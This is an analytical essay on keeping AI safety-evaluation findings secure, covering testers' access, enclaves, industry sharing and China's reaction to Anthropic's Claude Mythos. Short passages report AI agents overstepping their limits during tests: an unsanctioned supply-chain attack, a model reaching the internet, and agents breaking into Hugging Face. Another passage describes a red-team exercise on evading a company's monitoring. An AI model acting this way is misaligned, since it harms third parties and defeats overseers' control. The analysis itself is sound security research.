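In the invented virus-prompt case, five of the 39 people who saw the exact wording worked for the outside evaluator. At the assumed risk of 0.5% per person, excluding those five would lower the chance of a leak in a year from about 18% to about 16%. Outsiders therefore add little risk through their numbers, but they also bring their own computers and chat systems, and one organisation may hold the findings of several competing developers.

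Outside access has led to at least one serious leak. In February 2023 Meta sent copies of its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and somebody soon posted the full weights on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, attribute the leak to a mixture of errors and weak protection. Most outside testers of closed models now send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers, rather than receiving a copy.

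The same study, which the London defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, rates the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high, its top grade. But overall it ranks those results among the least dangerous things to share. The ratings, which the study describes as indicative, reflect consultations with 39 experts and don't cover government testers.

### What testers receive, and what they may publish

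The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Developers cooperate voluntarily. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published when it was called the AI Safety Institute, lists what it needs for a good test, including a version of the model trained without refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the developer's own test results. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A thief who got into the institute might therefore find much of what the companies leave out of their system cards.

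The AI Safety Institute divides its staff into groups with named members, who see only what their role requires. It has one code name for each main AI company and another for each test of an unreleased model, so an overheard remark reveals less. It also wants guarantees that developers won't log its test questions. The institute said that it kept its methods confidential because someone who knew them could manipulate the results, and that it would publish only a selection of its findings (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

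The British institute that tests AI models does let journalists in. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Star, describes how a model eventually gave the institute's red team a recipe for a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed not to name the model to readers, but at least one newsroom knew which model had failed.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The announcement doesn't include the results or the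 rules for storing them.

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has a confidentiality policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the policy mainly addresses leaks through conversation and computer systems, but also limits what a disloyal employee could take. The policy covers METR's relationships with developers as well as its access to their models. METR can learn a great deal during a review. For one section of an Anthropic risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

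METR's freedom to publish has varied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI's outside testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement before GPT-5's release and needed approval to publish findings from that period. They could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model. Sato, commenting on METR's behalf, listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

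METR had more freedom in early 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also received non-public information, such as how the companies used the models internally, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the joint publication, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Irregular, a commercial tester, sells evaluations and security audits to both AI developers and governments, according to the disclosure statement in the study by Gekker and colleagues. It publishes some case studies, but what a commercial tester can reveal normally depends on its contract with the client.

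Outside tests can also cause incidents. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a wrong setting during testing by Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October the AI Security Institute published an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services the target relies on.

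### One tester, several developers

Suppose five developers each use a different tester, and each tester has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is about 10%, and a breach would usually expose one developer. If all five use the same tester, the chance falls to 2%, but a breach exposes all of them. The average loss is the same in both cases.

That calculation assumes that attackers try equally hard everywhere, but a foreign service would put more effort into the shared tester. The tester's files would also let the service compare the five companies and see which was ahead. On the other hand, one large tester can afford better security than five small ones.

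Intruders can also combine leaks from different outsiders. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a group that gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, the training-data supplier, to guess where the model was. Neither leak came from an evaluator, but an evaluator's notes about how a company organises its systems could help intruders in the same way.

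Some testers may hold dangerous material that didn't come from a developer. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that Canal said he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws in a test with 20 of them would be worth $1 million to $2 million, and a thief could use them without access to an AI model.

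### Sharing with competitors

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its director told Congress that all six had voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum publishes general guidance but keeps this exchange private. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese distillation, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute.

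If the developer in the virus-prompt case shared the wording with five people at each of the other five companies, 64 people would have seen it. The chance of a leak in a year would rise from about 18% to about 27%. Jailbreaks written for one model sometimes work on others, so sharing the wording would let those companies check whether it defeated their own safeguards. Checking quickly and then deleting the wording would reduce the added risk.

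Legal uncertainty may keep the companies from sharing this much. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, and on when information companies volunteer to the government could become public. According to FDD, US authorities said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to violate antitrust law, but made an exception for information that might reveal important business details or affect prices. A finding about an unreleased model could well fall under it. Even without legal worries, a company has little reason to tell its closest competitors how capable its next model is.

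### Do governments guard secrets better?

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaking into systems connected with the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The suspected breaches involved Artex, an AI tool that automates parts of an attack. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, describes the CIA and FBI networks as sensitive.

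That description may be misleading, at least for the CIA. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* reports that the CIA system was an unclassified tool for analysing open sources. A US official told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified information and had been resolved. The suspected intrusions linked to Artex involved the FBI's National Crime Information Center (a law enforcement database) and systems at the Agriculture Department. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

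The public evidence about who carried out the breaches is also thin. The FBI had warned about Artex in November, but it did not mention these breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft found a China-aligned group using the tool against hundreds of organisations, but Artex is open-source, so others can use it too. Researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusation and said Beijing opposed "politically motivated disinformation".

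Nothing published suggests that these hackers wanted AI test results, and the three systems were not obvious places to look for them. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has been a target before. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. China denied responsibility. Anyone with that access could have read any test summary emailed to her.

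Governments can offer protection that developers lack. Their classified networks are separate from the ordinary internet, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, where staff have security clearances. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers that no company could find out, and Gekker and colleagues recommend that they share more of this knowledge with developers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. If so, some of the most sensitive test questions would originate with governments.

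But vetting also creates sensitive records that can be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. US officials blamed China, which denied that its government was involved. The forms ask about debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a foreign service would want to know about before approaching a cleared tester.

A finding also has to leave the classified network before the developer can act on it. Most engineers who fix filters have no clearance, so officials must get them clearances, give them a vaguer account, or leave the problem unfixed. In *Early lessons*, the UK institute said it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might relate to national security.

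The method of breaking encryption is therefore probably better kept on a government network than on a company's, since few people need it and it must stay secret for decades. A government network offers much less protection to a jailbreak that has to be sent back to the company within days.

Developers can also choose which governments get early access to a model. Anthropic reportedly didn't give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected US organisations can use the model. Anthropic hadn't confirmed a reason, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. If Anthropic wanted fewer people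 to know about the model, it also lost testers whose earlier findings had led it to improve its defences.

### Testing a model without seeing it

A tester wants to examine the model closely, and the developer may want to see the tester's questions to check the result, but each would prefer to keep its own information private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem. It uses "information" broadly, to include access to the model and knowledge of what the other side is doing.

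One answer is a hardware enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts data while working on it, so that even the person running the machine can't normally read it. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to guard against both model theft and accidental exposure, and say the developer should provide them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for running safety tests inside an enclave. In simplified form, such an audit works as follows.

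1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test. They compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint. This is called attestation. Both sides check that the right program is running.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
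4. The program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
5. The enclave releases the score with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program.

The tester evaluates the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. If the developer later runs the model for customers in another enclave, the customers can check that it is the model that was tested.

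The protection requires little extra computing. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the protected mode of a widely used AI chip slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. A test that normally takes 24 hours would need less than two hours more. Adapting the test software and checking that the program can't leak the weights are likely to take most of the extra effort. The largest models also run on many chips at once, which makes the set-up harder. The prototype tested a version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so it was much less demanding than a test of a secret model that a state wants to steal.

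Enclaves also have weaknesses that a state could exploit. In October 2025 researchers reported an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the developer and the tester would still have to agree on who guards it.

An enclave is less useful for red-teaming, because a red-teamer has to read each answer before deciding what to try next. It also can't hide the result from the people who need to act on it. But it would still reduce the number of people who have to see the questions.

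Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, then proves mathematically that a particular answer came from that model, without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 5,000 answers would take 52 days on one machine, and longer for leading models, which are much larger. The developer also has to see the questions to produce the proof, so this method would not keep a test secret from the developer.

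### Evaluators inside the company

On the day of the report about the hacked agencies, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. One way to do this is to embed them, giving them a desk and an account inside the company.

Testers have good reasons to want this under the present arrangements. Axios reports that some have only days to study a model before its release, and that researchers often share a single restricted connection with other testers. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that checking a model just before release is too late because it can do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal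 test.

Embedding evaluators at the developer also helps secrecy, because the evidence can stay on the developer's computers. A remote tester keeps answers, notes and drafts on its own systems, which a foreign service could attack instead of the developer's. But embedded evaluators are likely to learn more than remote ones, and they will still remember some of it after they leave.

METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic is a small precedent for giving outside testers sensitive access. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the red-teamer worked inside the company, imagining that he was an evil Claude and working out how to start a rogue operation without getting caught. He presumably left knowing some gaps in Anthropic's monitoring better than most of its employees did. If a few such people tested one company after another, a foreign intelligence service would have a short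 list of valuable people to approach.

The added risk still looks modest. If 20 employees know a company's list of gaps, adding three evaluators would raise the chance of a leak in a year from about 10% to about 11%, on the same assumption as before. This estimate holds only if the evaluators are about as trustworthy as the employees, so the company should vet them in the same way. In return, evaluators might help the company find and repair faults that its staff have missed and a spy could use, such as the biological filters that blocked nothing in Anthropic's contractor traffic for almost a year.

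Embedded evaluators could also settle some disputes about security. When the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's systems were vulnerable to state-backed hackers, the company replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to those systems. Anthropic couldn't make that objection to an evaluator who had spent months working inside the company.

The public benefit of outside testing depends on what the evaluators may publish. If a company can veto what they write, it takes on the extra risk of a leak while outsiders learn little. METR's agreements for its joint report gave the companies no such veto, though METR says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. A reasonable compromise would let the company remove details that help an attacker but not change the conclusions.

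Companies might also want to stop an evaluator from working for a competitor immediately afterwards, but this would be difficult because so few people can do the work. METR alone lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

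## Did the published findings on Claude Mythos change Beijing's view of the threat?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model too good at hacking to release, and explained in some detail how it knew, so Beijing didn't have to steal the finding. Over the next five months Chinese commentators, companies and officials responded in public. Their responses are probably the fullest record so far of how a rival state reacts to a safety evaluation, though they are mostly statements rather than decisions.

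### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems.

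The previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working attacks when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to do this. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any other developer of coding models could eventually expect something similar.

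The team also published its method. It put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and separate copies then searched different files. Finally, another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A Chinese developer could imitate this set-up quickly, but would need a strong enough model to get the same results.

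Anthropic withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. For some of these flaws, it published only a digital fingerprint of the document describing each one. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that the company had it in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, which meant by 20 August for flaws reported by 7 April.

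Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

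The April announcement also contained clues about intentions. Anthropic named China among the states whose hackers threatened civilian infrastructure and military readiness, and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

The British government's testers confirmed some of the findings. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden data. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

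The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

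A Chinese analyst might discount praise from a US ally's institute. The repaired flaws were harder to dismiss because OpenBSD's source code is public, so any specialist could compare the code before and after the repair.

### Chinese reactions from April to August

Chinese technology writers mostly believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem", with few people loudly doubting them. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Dario Amodei's views, but many programmers there like it anyway. ChinaTalk used Claude to draft the translations.

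Commentators who believed the finding didn't necessarily trust the company. A writer at Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic running a protection racket, warning that dangerous AI was coming and then selling its help to companies whose values it approved of. The writer also expected weaker developers to find it harder even to learn how the best models work. Another commentator, Cyber Zen Heart, saw both a pricing strategy and real concern about safety. None of these people spoke for the government, and ChinaTalk chose whom to translate.

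At a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore soon afterward, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's delegates to let Beijing use Mythos, and they refused. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of a *New York Times* report from May, notes that this wasn't a formal government request, although such meetings often serve to test an idea before diplomats take it up. The request suggests that people in China's policy world took the model seriously, but it doesn't show how seriously, because they had little to lose by asking.

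By June, Chinese security companies were selling their own answers to Mythos. On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told an industry conference that China must have a Mythos of its own. The Chinese transcript, Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), shows that he had followed the published findings closely. He cited the OpenBSD flaw, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, the $100 million of free use Anthropic had offered its partners, and the more than 200 organisations in the scheme. He compared the model to a nuclear weapon for computer networks. He also complained that US organisations could use it to search Chinese software for flaws while Chinese organisations weren't even allowed to look at it.

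Zhou claimed that finding a valuable flaw might now cost less than $1,000 in computing power. The OpenBSD figures would support this if all of the several dozen findings were valuable, but most probably weren't. He also had a commercial interest, since he used the speech to launch one AI system that searches for flaws and another that defends networks.

*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an unsigned trade article with a somewhat sensational tone, describes a wider mobilisation. Xidian University formed an alliance with other universities and companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, to train security specialists. The alliance opened a range for practising cyberattack and defence, and a Xidian team released an AI model for cryptography research. These projects probably weren't a response to Anthropic alone, because the April announcement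 was less than three months old, and that is little time to bring eight universities together and build a practice range.

Bloomberg published the first detailed report on officials' views in August. In The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, people familiar with the matter said officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. They said Beijing wasn't preparing immediate action against US developers but was drawing up possible responses in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. China's foreign ministry referred Bloomberg's questions to other authorities, and its commerce ministry didn't reply. The report is the most direct public evidence of what officials privately believed, but its unnamed sources may have wanted Washington to read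 it.

### What the minister wrote

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article under his own name in the journal of China's internet regulator. The second of the six AI risks he listed was that AI was transforming cyberattack and defence, and he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack.

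Chen's wording is milder than that headline. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes him in Chinese as calling the two models a sign (標誌) that AI is making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) translates his description of the new phase as "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

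Chen attributed the danger to "some countries and organizations" that can find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into a route of attack, and carry out complex hacks. Anthropic and the UK institute had publicly reported all of these abilities, so Chen could have written the passages quoted abroad without secret intelligence.

Mythos took up only a small part of Chen Yixin's article, which also covered the risks of political rumours and propaganda, data leaks, US technology controls, strain on how China governs society, and changes in warfare. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) links the article to the national security reforms in China's five-year plan, so the ministry had reasons to publish on AI apart from Mythos.

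### Belief, messaging and policy

A security minister who warns of a threat may want more influence and money for his agency, as his US counterparts may. Chen's article is therefore weak evidence of how frightened he was. It's better evidence that, five months after the announcement, he expected his readers to recognise Mythos as an example of AI that hacks.

Outsiders don't know what Chinese officials believed in March, before Anthropic published anything, so any change is hard to measure. Chinese officials had probably assumed for years that US agencies hacked China. Zhou told his audience that Western powers had long collected and bought software flaws, and that foreign state hackers had hidden in Chinese networks for long periods. The April findings could have changed Beijing's estimate of how fast and how cheaply Washington could attack its computers, but they are very unlikely to have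 changed its view of whether Washington was willing to.

There is even less evidence of a change in policy. Chen called for a platform to monitor AI risks and for regular guidance to companies and government departments. The day after his article appeared, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, but Martin points out that the framework is guidance, not law, and concentrates on autonomous agents and robots. So far there is no public sign that the government adopted a budget or an order because of Mythos. The products Zhou launched belong to a private company, which had its own reasons to talk about the danger.

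The findings may have affected Beijing's approach to China's own models. The Business Times reports that officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful Chinese systems. A social media account with links to the state broadcaster, which often signals official thinking, proposed that developers release future models in tiers, with access depending on how capable and risky each model is. This resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos, though Anthropic's example may not have inspired it.

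### Other reasons for alarm

Anthropic had described a powerful tool and refused to let China use it, so some of the anger may have been about exclusion rather than danger. But Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, and the users ChinaTalk described in April took the rivalry for granted. Exclusion became a security complaint once people believed the model could find flaws in software China depends on. Few officials would worry about being shut out of a weak model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

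Exclusion helps explain why attitudes in the industry hardened. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who wrote in September that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared a society in which a few companies kept the best systems for a tiny minority. Someone could fear such a monopoly without having read any of the hacking test results.

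The US government's actions may have persuaded Beijing more than anything Anthropic published. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer models. Anthropic temporarily switched both off. About two weeks later the government let it release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Zhou said that Washington had justified the restrictions by pointing to a jailbreak of Fable 5. He thought jailbreaks were too common to explain such a drastic step, and concluded that Washington had recognised a strategic weapon.

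His inference goes too far, but it is partly reasonable. A government order to stop selling a product is better evidence of what the product can do than the company's own claims, which may be exaggerated, because the government gives up revenue and annoys allies by issuing it. The order can't explain the reactions in April, but it may explain much of the official concern that followed.

The dispute over distillation explains some of the hostility in August. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, and China's commerce ministry answered that it would take "all necessary measures". But the dispute doesn't explain why Chen used Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of hacking. If retaliation had been his main purpose, he could have attacked both companies under his separate heading on US technology controls.

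Bargaining probably explains the timing better. Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington on 24 September, eleven days after the article, and officials planned AI talks before the meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a Chinese rebuke to Anthropic at the end of August. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the *New York Times* that Chen's warning amounted to drawing a red line before the talks. UDN's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡* reports that around the same time the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development a "Cold War script".

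Gao's reading doesn't show that Chen was bluffing, because a government can use a real fear as leverage in negotiations. Bloomberg's sources also said that China wanted a fairly warm atmosphere for Xi's visit, which gave Chen a reason to play the threat down and may be why he didn't accuse anyone of an attack.

China's own experience with such models is the hardest explanation to rule out. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product, and identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. According to TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026), security researchers had told the *Wall Street Journal* in June that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could match Mythos at some security tasks.

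If students and a commercial developer could get results like these, the Ministry of State Security could presumably get them too. It may also have had reports from spies. By September its officials may have relied more on their own tests than on anything Anthropic had published. This explanation is weaker for April, when Zhipu hadn't yet released its new model and Chinese writers were responding directly to Anthropic's announcement.

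### A similar model that caused less alarm

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, which sceptics cite as a reason to worry less about Mythos. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version Chen named, also took full control of the UK institute's simulated company network in its best attempt.

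Chen gave the two companies' models equal prominence. Yet the officials' complaints that Bloomberg reported in August focused on Mythos and Anthropic, and Zhou had cited Mythos as the example of what China should build. If test results alone determined the reaction, OpenAI's model should have provoked a similar one.

Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos, its list of chosen partners and Amodei's statements about China may all have made the model seem more threatening. But Mythos also came first, and people are usually less surprised by the second model to show an ability, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the presentation mattered as well as the findings.

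The publications almost certainly shaped what Chinese technology writers and security companies believed, because both groups repeated the details and based arguments on them. The publications probably also added to officials' fears, though the export order and China's own tests may have contributed more. The case doesn't show that Beijing changed its strategy, and it can't show how Beijing would treat a finding its experts couldn't check.

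### If Anthropic had kept quiet

In late March Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of Mythos, and Zhou recalled that shares in US security companies fell sharply after the leak. If he was right that the leak caused the fall, investors believed a leaked document within days. But Anthropic published its findings less than two weeks later, so nobody knows how Beijing would have judged the draft alone.

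An analyst can conclude little from an announcement without evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in Beijing sees a 30% chance that a US company has a model that can find serious flaws in large numbers. He then obtains a company report claiming that it does. If he thinks such a report is three times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it's false, his estimate should rise to 56%. He then examines several flaws that the company says its model found, and considers this evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true. His estimate should now be about 93%. If he had only the report, his estimate would stay at 56%, or be lower if he suspected that somebody had planted it.

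Repairing the flaws in complete secrecy would also have been difficult, as it later was with the encryption weaknesses. Anthropic had to report the flaws to the software's maintainers, and open-source projects publish their repairs, so Chinese programmers who use the same software might have noticed a sudden rush of fixes for serious flaws.

A late discovery would probably have made US intentions look worse. If Beijing had learned in September that an American company had hidden such a model since the spring, while discussing its offensive abilities with Washington, it could easily have concluded that US agencies had spent the summer searching Chinese networks for ways in. Publication didn't prevent that suspicion. Zhou said the United States would never miss a chance to turn the model into a weapon. But he also told his audience Project Glasswing's first purpose was defence, which he could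 hardly have known if Anthropic hadn't announced it.

Alarm in China might have come soon even if Anthropic had said nothing. If Zhipu's model was as good at finding flaws as the researchers said, Chinese developers could have discovered by the summer what such systems can do. Anthropic's announcement would then have brought the alarm forward by only a few months, unless it also prompted Zhipu to work on the problem.

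## When would new information change a rival's strategy?

Chinese technology writers believed what Anthropic published about Mythos, but there is no public sign that it changed Beijing's policy. A finding can change a government's strategy only if three things happen.

1. The government learns something new. If it already assumes the worst, a document that confirms the worst adds nothing.
2. It believes the finding enough to revise its estimate of the threat.
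3. The new estimate crosses a point where another action becomes better than the present one.

That point depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a rival government is considering whether to mobilise, which here means taking thousands of programmers off other work to repair its software. If it mobilises for nothing, it wastes an amount *C*. If it doesn't mobilise and the threat is real, it loses an amount *L*. It should mobilise when it thinks the threat is more likely than

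*C* / (*C* + *L*)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10% if failing to prepare would be nine times as harmful as preparing unnecessarily.

### A public report and a stolen memo

The figures in this example are invented. A rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a US developer has a dangerous hacking model, and it would mobilise at 50%. The developer then publishes a report saying it has such a model. The rival thinks the developer had a 90% chance of publishing this report if it has the model, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, since companies exaggerate.

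In 100 situations like this one, the model exists in 20, and 18 of those produce a report. The other 80 produce 24 false reports. So 18 of the 42 reports are true, and a report raises the rival's estimate that the model exists from 20% to 43%, but the rival still doesn't mobilise.

Now suppose the rival steals an internal memo that makes the same claim, instead of reading it in a public report. Employees have less reason to exaggerate to each other, so the rival puts the chance of finding such a memo at 90% if the claim is true and only 5% if it is false. In 100 cases, that gives 18 true memos and 4 false ones. The rival's estimate that the claim is true rises to 82%, and it mobilises.

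The theft changes the rival's strategy only because the rival thinks false memos are rarer than false reports. Even if a developer with a dangerous model were certain to announce it, the public report would raise the rival's estimate only to 45%. But if outside testers had confirmed the report, so that the rival put the chance of a false one at 10%, its estimate would rise to 69%, which means a well-checked publication can change the rival's strategy as a theft would.

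A rival with a threshold of 10% would have mobilised already, so neither document would matter to it. Only reassuring news could change its mind. Real governments also make many decisions, each with its own threshold. A regulator might issue guidance to companies at 30%, while the army waits for 80%. In that case, the public report would lead only to guidance.

#### If somebody planted the memo

The stolen memo is convincing only as long as the rival thinks nobody meant it to be found. There are precedents for planting such material. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), the United States apparently fed the Soviet Union misleading details about its stealth aircraft in the 1980s.

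Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that US counterintelligence would plant a memo about the hacking model if the model didn't exist. The chance of finding a false memo then rises from 5% to 24%, and the rival's estimate after reading it falls from 82% to 48%. That is just below the threshold, so this fairly modest suspicion is enough to keep the rival from acting on the stolen memo.

The rival would also have to ask what whoever planted the information wanted. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. If that were the aim, the rival would serve it by mobilising. A developer that really had the model might instead plant a memo saying that the project had failed.

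A second source helps the rival only if the same deceiver couldn't have planted false information in both, so ten memos from one server may be little better than one.

### When silence is bad news

Seeing no report also lowers the rival's estimate that the model is dangerous. In the example, there is no report for 2 of the 20 dangerous models and 56 of the 80 other cases, so the estimate falls from 20% to about 3%. This assumes that a developer with a dangerous model would nearly always announce it.

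Suppose the developer is more likely to publish reassuring results than alarming ones. It stays silent in 90% of cases where the model is dangerous and 30% of cases where it isn't. Silence then raises the estimate to 43%, the same as the public report did.

Grossman (1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (1981, *Good News and Bad News*) explain why silence can become even more revealing. They studied sellers who know how good their products are. In Milgrom's analysis, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

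Economists call the process behind this "unravelling". For example, five developers might have models that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, where a higher score means a safer model. The developers can stay silent, but they can't lie, because readers can check any score they publish.

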